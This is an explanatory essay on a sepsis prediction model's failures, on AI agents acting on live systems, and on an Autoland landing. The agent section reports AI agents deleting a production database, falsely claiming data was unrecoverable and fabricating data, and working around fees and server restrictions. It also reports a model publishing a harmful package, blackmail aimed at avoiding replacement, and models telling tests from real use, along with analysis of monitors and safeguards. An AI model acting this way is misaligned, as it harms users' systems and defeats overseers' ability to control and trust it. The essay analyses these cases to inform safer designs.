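### How the model scored patients

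Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States, and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to 4% higher mortality. Doctors can miss sepsis because early signs such as fever and confusion are common in other illnesses. They can't give everyone antibiotics just in case, because needless antibiotics also do harm.

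Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic records, built the first version of its model as a logistic regression. A model of this kind multiplies each input x by a fixed weight w, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 100:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The inputs included vital signs, laboratory results and medications, and the software recalculated the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggested alerting staff at a score between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six.

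### The 2021 evaluation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against outcomes for 27,697 Michigan patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these patients' 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

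The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 843 of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. In most of these 843 cases, doctors had already given antibiotics in time. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly and who could have benefited most from an alert.

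Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as accepting Epic's analysis but objecting to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. The objection is fair because a billing code is a poor guide to the hour a patient fell ill.

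### COVID-19 and distribution shift

In April 2020, nurses at Michigan reported that the model was raising too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. They lined up the data by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

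| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which sent many of the healthier patients home, but that explains only part of the rise in alerts relative to patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have equalled only 14% of the 6,634 patients in the fifth row. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients in the remaining beds.

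This is a case of distribution shift, a change in the environment that makes new data differ from the data a model was trained on. If x is a patient's record and y is whether the patient has sepsis, the data follow a joint distribution with two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first part, P(x), describes which patients are in the hospital. Suppose the number of patients with fever, fast breathing and low oxygen doubles, and 30% of them still have bacterial sepsis. The model's scores for them are as accurate as before, but the nurses have twice as many alerts to answer.

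P(y | x) is the probability that a patient with a given record has bacterial sepsis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital used to have 100 patients with the same record, of whom 30 had bacterial sepsis. During the outbreak it has 300, and still only 30 have bacterial sepsis, because the rest have COVID-19. The correct risk for each of them has fallen to 10%, but a model with fixed weights still estimates 30%.

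Both kinds of change probably happened in 2020, but Wong and colleagues counted alerts, not their accuracy, so their data can't show how much of each there was. They add that hospitals design their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment.

An anomaly score for each patient would not necessarily have caught the change, because one patient with a fever and low oxygen is not unusual on a ward. It was unusual to have two hundred such patients, but the model scored each patient separately.

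Distribution shift also occurs between hospitals. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere may therefore face this shift from the first day.

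### When the model picks up the doctor's suspicion

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model's correct predictions came early enough to be useful. They analysed 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis, and used each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off points. The last cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

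| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of cases flagged | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

This is because the model's inputs included orders and treatments. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. At 2:20 the software recalculates the score, which jumps because of the order, and raises an alert. At 2:55 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria. An evaluation that counts any alert before the criteria are met would credit the model with detecting sepsis 35 minutes early, but the alert gave the doctor no new information.

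This sequence is common. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

The same inputs do more harm when staff have overlooked an infection. The patient then has no blood culture or antibiotics on record, so the model gives a lower score, and is less likely to raise a much-needed alarm, than it would for an equally sick patient whose doctor suspected infection.

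A doctor's suspicion is still good evidence of sepsis, and a model whose only job was to estimate the probability of sepsis should use it. Dietterich wants AI systems to keep track of their human team for this kind of reason. But Epic's model combined "the patient has sepsis" and "the doctor suspects sepsis" into one number. A belief state would keep them as separate facts, and an alert would be worth sending when the first is probable and the second isn't.

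The AUROC of 0.47 probably exaggerates the problem. Patients who developed sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. With one score every 20 minutes, patients without sepsis had about 258 chances to reach a high score, compared with 15 for those with sepsis. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model may therefore come from having earlier and scantier data. The rest is what one would expect if Epic's model relied on the orders.

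Epic replied that other organisations using the model with different workflows had published good results for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

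Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Across the four systems, the new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. So it seems to depend much less on medications and procedures, although its inputs still include them.

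That is an improvement, but the alerts remain hard to use. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop it within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold that caught 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected.

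The 60% figure also omits some patients. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of the other 70%, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Results also depend on the unit of measurement. At Michigan, the new version had an AUROC of 0.82 when each encounter counted once, but 0.75 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted each prediction separately and checked it against what happened in the next four hours. The higher figure is relevant to a hospital drawing up a watch list, while the lower one is relevant to a nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside now. Many researchers evaluate such models patient by patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction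 Model of Sepsis* (2026).

Even the labels used to score the alarms partly reflect the staff's suspicions. The definition in the 2026 validation requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated for infection counts as not having sepsis. The definition can also place the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset time this definition gives. A model can therefore raise an alarm several hours before the official onset and still be later than a good doctor.

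### Do patients do better?

The 2026 validation didn't measure deaths or other outcomes. The best-known outcome figures are for a competitor, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University and now sold by Bayesian Health. The main study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

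The study compares patients whose doctors responded quickly with patients whose doctors didn't, and the system was used for both groups. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias, because doctors may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients with obvious infections, and those patients might have done better anyway. Cleveland Clinic (2025), which has invested in the company, nevertheless wrote when announcing a wider rollout that the system's performance and high adoption had "led to" the reduction.

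On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026), the US medical device regulator, cleared Bayesian Health's system for use on adults whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The earlier device that the FDA compared it with works only after a doctor has ordered a blood culture. But the new system's 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, so it could pick up doctors' suspicions as Epic's model did. Innolitics' *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc. · SAK · Apr 30, 2026 · General Hospital* (2026) reports that in validation at four hospitals, the system flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases and left 89.5% of other patients unflagged. These figures don't separate early predictions from late ones, so they don't show how accurate the system is before anyone suspects sepsis.

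Other studies compare outcomes before and after a system was introduced. Sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after the introduction of one deep learning model for emergency departments, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025). The systematic review puts the relative reduction at 17% and rates this design as stronger than the TREWS study's, because the researchers adjusted for patient mix, season and existing trends. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (2026) found that the share of sepsis patients admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4% after a hospital introduced the BIAlert-Sepsis system. But the "before" period began in 2011, and much else in a hospital changes in that time. The study also excluded the COVID-19 period, which would have been the hardest test of the system.

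Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients in the group with machine learning alerts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster antibiotics plausibly save lives, so these systems probably help some patients, but it is still unclear how many.

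### Noticing that the hospital has changed

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs and alerts on the same day, without knowing who turned out to have sepsis. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert at the 24 hospitals stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. One week after the week of the first case, it was 10.6%, while the number of alerts per day still looked normal because there were fewer patients. A chart of the share could have given a warning about two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts, though it would have shown only that something had changed, not whether the alerts had become less accurate.

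Measuring accuracy requires labels that record who really had sepsis, and these arrive late. An automatic definition based on cultures, antibiotics and organ function needs up to a few days of further data. A definition that uses diagnostic codes can't be applied until after discharge. The sepsis patients in Kamran and colleagues' study stayed for a median of 11 days, and a quarter stayed more than 21 days.

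The hospital then needs about 190 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of cases caught. Michigan had about 11 a day during the 2026 validation, so it would reach 190 in 17 days and have an answer in about three weeks with automatic labels, or four to six weeks with codes. A hospital with one case a day would need more than six months. For comparison, in 2020 the share of patients with alerts more than doubled in three weeks.

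Late labels can also be misleading, because the model's alerts change what happens to patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that a model can look worse the more harm it prevents. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help, and the model flags 100 patients, including 30 of those 50. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 15 of the 30 from deteriorating. The records then show 15 correct alerts out of 100 instead of 30, and the model appears to have caught 15 of 35 cases (43%) instead of 30 of 50 (60%). Based on these figures, a hospital might retire a model that was working well.

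They propose to correct for this by estimating how much the model has changed the rate of bad outcomes:

true precision = observed precision − CE / P(A)

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes, and P(A) is the share of patients it flags. In the example, CE is −15/1,000 and P(A) is 0.1, which gives 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, the right answer. The method worked in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works and so far handles only one prediction per patient, while a sepsis model makes dozens.

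The opposite error can also occur with sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition, a false alarm can become an official case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced.

Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would avoid both errors, but it is hard to justify once staff depend on them.

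*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. An example plan in *SMART* (2026), a proposal for documenting clinical AI, calls for a review every quarter and a new validation if the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC drops below 0.72. These are sensible triggers, but a hospital that held its review at the start of March 2020, just before COVID-19 admissions surged, would not have held another until June.

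A faster check is to have doctors review a sample of flagged patients as soon as the share of patients flagged changes. Doctors also make mistakes, but they know that there is a pandemic when they judge each case. If 12% of alerts are normally correct, a sample of 100 should contain about 12 real cases. Three or fewer would occur by chance less than once in 500 samples, so the hospital would have good reason to pause the alerts or raise the threshold within days.

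## AI agents working on live computer systems

A software agent built on a language model works with files, accounts, permissions and websites. It perceives them as text, such as the output of a command, the contents of a page or an error message. An agent acts on its own conclusions, unlike Epic's sepsis model, which only scored patients and left treatment to doctors. A single command from an agent can delete years of records in less than a second.

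### What an agent has to know

The text an agent reads often leaves out the facts that matter most:

- Whether the system is real or a copy. Developers keep a production system for real users and one or more copies for testing. A good copy has the same tables and file names as the original, so an agent can seldom tell them apart by their contents.
- What has changed since it last looked. A colleague may have saved a new file in a folder that the agent listed ten minutes ago.
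- What its permissions cover. A password that opens a database proves that the agent can change the data, but not that anyone wants it to.
- What can be undone. An engineer can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has read.
- What people have asked it not to touch. Such requests often exist only in a conversation, and nothing in the system itself reflects them.

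### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application by giving plain-English instructions to an agent from Replit. The agent deleted the production database even though Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which ruled out changes to the live system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025).

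The freeze was a request in a conversation, and no software enforced it. Lemkin had reason to doubt it would hold. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post of 18 July in which he complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. An empty result can mean that a table has no rows, the query was sent to the wrong place or the connection is faulty. A second, read-only query could have helped to tell these apart safely.

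The word "panicked" explains little, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account, like one a person in the same position might write. The same is true of the agent's admission of a "catastrophic error in judgment", which Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes. The admission also doesn't establish how much the freeze influenced the agent when it ran the command. The agent could repeat the rule afterwards, which suggests that it had the rule available and disregarded it, but a rule from early in a long conversation can have less and less influence on what a model does.

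The agent then made a second mistake by reporting that nobody could restore the data. Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to the software engineer Jack Vanlightly. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained in a public post that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

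The agent lacked this information about its own environment and should have reported that. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. The agent also reportedly fabricated reports and user data, which Lemkin took for a cover-up. It may have been one, but language models also produce false data when they have no real data, for no identifiable purpose.

### Losing track of changes

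A few days later, Vanlightly writes, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was trying it out. By Gupta's reconstruction, the agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file into a missing folder can rename the file instead, and the next move then overwrites it. The agent moved one file after another in this way. It could have prevented the loss by listing the folders once after trying to create the new one.

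In terms of Dietterich's loop, the agent predicted the next state but skipped the observation. Even if such mistakes are rare, at least one becomes likely over a long task. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a change at each step, its chance of missing at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline, under rules about refunds and exchanges. The researchers checked whether each agent left the database in the same state as a correct agent would have. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop, its chance of completing the same task correctly eight times in a row was below 25%.

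In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, started each of five runs with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. In some failed runs, an agent assumed that goods had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine with them and never recovered. The failures were not clearly connected to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

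Both tests used models that are now obsolete, and today's agents would score far higher. The gap between the average run and the worst one still matters, because one bad run out of five can damage a company's only production database even if the other four go well.

The most reliable way to keep an agent from acting on stale information is to have the database check for it, rather than depend on the model's memory. The database can attach a version number to each record and accept a change only if the agent supplies the current number. Suppose the agent reads version 41 of a customer's record, and a colleague then corrects the address, creating version 42. If the agent tries to delete the record using number 41, the database rejects the request, and the agent has to read the record again. Programmers have long used this method to keep people from overwriting one another's work.

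### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes at length from the report's account of the best-known case.

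Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a police page about an unsolved murder that included a form for tips. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms in general. The empty name field is consistent with these instructions, so the model may well have followed them as it understood them.

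Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. If so, the model treated the page as material for an exercise and may never have considered whether the site was real. In Endsley's terms, it perceived the form correctly but failed to comprehend that a detective might read the tip, or to project what the detective might then do.

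The false tip that Anthropic's Claude submitted did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Most of the other cases are harder to explain as misunderstandings. Anthropic calls the pattern "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In one case, a model got data from a state agency without paying the required fee. In another, a model that couldn't reach a scientific tool used a software flaw to run commands on the university server hosting the tool. Fortune also mentions a model that submitted forms on a government website when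 it should have stopped before submitting them.

A model that meets an obstacle has to work out whether the obstacle is a fault or a deliberate limit. A page that fails to load may only need a second attempt, while a demand for payment means the owner doesn't want to give the data away for free. The model that avoided the fee had met a deliberate limit, and it probably ignored that limit rather than mistaking it for a fault. The university case is less clear at first because a tool can be unavailable by accident, but ordinary repairs don't involve running commands on someone else's server.

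### Mistaken belief or disregard

Researchers can test whether a false belief causes a model's action by changing the information the model is given. If it does, correcting the belief should stop the action. In September 2026, Anthropic applied this method to earlier and more serious incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open.

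Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the record, with edited evidence:

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | What the incident and the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite considerable evidence of the real internet | Clearer signs of reality barely changed its actions, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| An internal research model | A complete replica of the internet | It stopped when it realised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued |
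| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | It went ahead much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack |

Opus 4.7 was largely right about its surroundings but wrong about its permissions. It assumed the company was a legitimate target because the model could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's.

The worst case involved Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. The Decoder reports that the model first reasoned that publishing it would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed the year 2026.

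An AI agent that treats a surprisingly late date as a sign of a simulation is making a mistake. A language model's training data end months before anyone uses it, so the real date is always later than the model's training would lead it to predict. A late date is about as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, so it is hardly evidence for either.

The instructions gave the model good reason to start out believing it was in a simulation. But if it began with a 1% probability that the internet was real, three independent signs, each ten times as likely on the real internet, would move the odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of 91%. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own, outside the task, were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system, so the bias seems to have come from the task the model was trying to finish.

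Mythos 5's biased belief doesn't fully explain what it did. When it saw a sign that the situation was real, it sometimes noted that its next step would work either way. In those cases, it acted without regard to whether the situation was real.

In July, Anthropic attributed these incidents mainly to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It now regrets making such strong claims based only on what the models wrote about their beliefs. The Replit agent's confession deserves the same caution because it is also a model's account of itself.

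The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Can a model tell a test from real use?

An agent that checks whether a database is real is using situational awareness in Endsley's sense. The same check can also reveal that the agent is being tested, and this second kind of awareness worries AI safety researchers. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models distinguish tests from real use on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both people and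 models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap with people.

An AUROC doesn't show how often a model is right when it concludes that it is in a test, because that also depends on how common tests are. Sahoo and colleagues give an example in which a model reasons that safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive questions, that its conversation has them, and that the conversation is therefore probably a safety evaluation. This conclusion doesn't follow, although they present it as a deduction, because ordinary conversations can also become more sensitive. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and 80% of tests and 2% of ordinary conversations have increasingly sensitive questions, then a conversation with such questions has about a 4% chance of being a test.

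A model's conclusion about whether a situation is real can change how it behaves. In its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic put models in a fictional company that planned to replace them and gave them the means to blackmail an executive. The Jerusalem Post reports misconduct in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first had to assess whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A test that the model recognised would therefore have made it look much safer than it was.

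The cybersecurity incidents suggest the opposite effect. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. This result can't show whether they would be more careful on a real system or would wrongly convince themselves that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

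To work safely, an agent must be able to distinguish a live system from a copy, but its evaluators would often prefer that it couldn't. They can mislead it by labelling a copy "production", but models may learn to distrust such labels. If 990 of the 1,000 "production" labels in a model's training were on copies, the model has good reason to doubt the label on a real hospital database.

An agent can often act well without knowing whether a system is real or a test copy. It can treat every system as real until it has proof that the system is a copy. This wastes some time on test systems, but much less than restoring a production database would take. A list of permitted systems and actions also helps, because it can be the same in tests and real use and so doesn't reveal which one the agent is in. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents specified which systems were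 in scope. According to a Korean digest of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks that clearly stated targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so clear instructions can't be the only protection.

### Safeguards outside the agent

Better models make fewer destructive mistakes, but don't eliminate them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's digest of an Anthropic safety document, reports that Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of coding tests in which evaluators had written the start of the model's response, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Opus 4.6. Such tests are deliberately hard, so the rates in ordinary work will be far lower, but the model alone is still not enough protection for a production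 database.

Separate credentials are the strongest of the simple safeguards. If the agent's password opens only the test database, the agent can't harm the production database even if it confuses the two. Replit began to separate its test and production databases after Lemkin's loss, and Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything, so that software would enforce a freeze. But separate credentials work only if the agent can't find others. In one of the October cases, Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them.

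An environment label, such as "production" in every reply from a database, gives the agent information it can't get from the database's contents. Anthropic's reruns are some evidence that labels help, since Opus 4.7 responded to signs about authorisation and even Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. They also suggest that a subtle label does little. A wrong label can be worse than none, as was the false statement of "no internet access" in the instructions. The label should therefore come from the system's configuration, and a program should test it before the agent starts, for example by trying to reach an outside website.

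Other software can monitor what the agent does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked its safeguards against the three cybersecurity incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three, and the filters that screen its coding agent's actions would have blocked two. Anthropic also built tools that blocked all the October cases. These are weak tests, because engineers who already know about an incident can design for it, and the results don't cover false alarms. Anthropic evidently wanted more assurance, since it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that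 its monitoring was reliable.

One monitor, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. NASA's DART spacecraft had the same weakness because its collision-avoidance system used the navigation data it should have been checking. A monitor needs evidence independent of the agent's reasoning, such as a record of which network addresses the agent has contacted.

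When an agent asks for confirmation before an irreversible step, it consults a person who may know about the freeze, the customer or the colleague who is still using the file. Lemkin asked for this, but the agent was able to skip it. The database therefore has to block the deletion until someone approves it.

People stop reading an AI agent's permission requests if there are too many, much as nurses tire of false sepsis alarms. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that, in internal use, its coding agent asked for permission 84% less often when engineers confined it to certain folders and network addresses and let it work freely within those limits. The figure doesn't show whether people catch more mistakes in the remaining requests.

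The wording of a request for approval also matters. If the agent describes the step itself, it may ask in good faith to "clear an empty test table", and the person will approve. The software that carries out the deletion should supply the facts instead, for example that the target is a production database with 2,400 records, last backed up nine hours ago.

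## An automatic landing in 2025 and Europe's aviation rules on AI

On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver while an automated voice on the radio announced that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, both pilots were awake and watching throughout. The system's information about the runway, terrain and aircraft was good enough, but its assessment of the people in the cockpit was wrong.

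### How the aircraft landed

The King Air, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984, had left Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes at length from a statement by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

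At that height a person without oxygen has only a few minutes of useful consciousness, so Garmin's equipment responds automatically. According to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, it immediately starts an emergency descent to 15,000 feet, and Autoland takes over if the pilots don't intervene. A pilot or passenger can also start Autoland with a red button.

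The operator says only that the system chose an airport "per Garmin criteria". Garmin's product descriptions list distance, fuel, weather, terrain, wind and runway length among these criteria. The runway must also have a satellite-guided approach that gives height as well as direction. Autoland then follows that approach, controls the engines, levels off just above the runway, touches down and brakes to a stop.

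In this case it chose runway 30 Right at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport. That is weak evidence of how well it chooses, because the airport was also the flight's planned destination, according to AvBrief.

The automated voice gave the aircraft's registration, reported "pilot incapacitation", and said the aircraft was two miles south of the airport and would land in 19 minutes. A King Air covers two miles in under a minute, so the system presumably needed the rest of the time to descend and line up with the runway. The controller handled other traffic for as long as he could, then closed the airport for the landing. Garmin says this was the first time Autoland, which is installed on more than 1,700 aircraft, had handled a real emergency from start to finish.

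### Checking the accounts against each other

In its first statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an emergency landing system "was activated". It didn't say who or what had activated the system. The operator later called reports of incapacitation incorrect and blamed them entirely on the automated messages.

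According to the operator's statement, Autoland engaged by itself when the cabin pressure fell too low, and the pilots then decided to leave it on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Headlines such as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* could suggest instead that the pilots switched Autoland on.

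Other details support parts of this account. The emergency call puzzled the local fire department because neither man needed treatment. The next day someone flew the aircraft to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). That is unusually low for a King Air on a long trip, but sensible if the cabin won't hold pressure, because pilots can breathe normally at that height.

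The radio silence is harder to explain. Two conscious pilots had about 20 minutes to correct the announcement, and the controller apparently never heard from them. The operator says they tried to communicate "as able within the constraints of the system", but doesn't name the constraints. Its statement is also the only account of what the pilots were thinking, and an operator has good reason to describe its crew's inaction as a decision. The case for a better design depends on the reason for the silence. If the pilots couldn't get a message out, Garmin has a radio problem to fix, but if they could have and didn't, the problem is more one of training.

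### What the system could sense about its crew

According to King Air Magazine, Autoland can start when someone presses the button, the cabin loses pressure, or the system determines that the pilot is incapacitated. The system detects the first two directly but has to infer incapacitation, mostly from the absence of any action by the pilot. This means a pilot who has fainted and one who has chosen to sit still and watch produce the same data.

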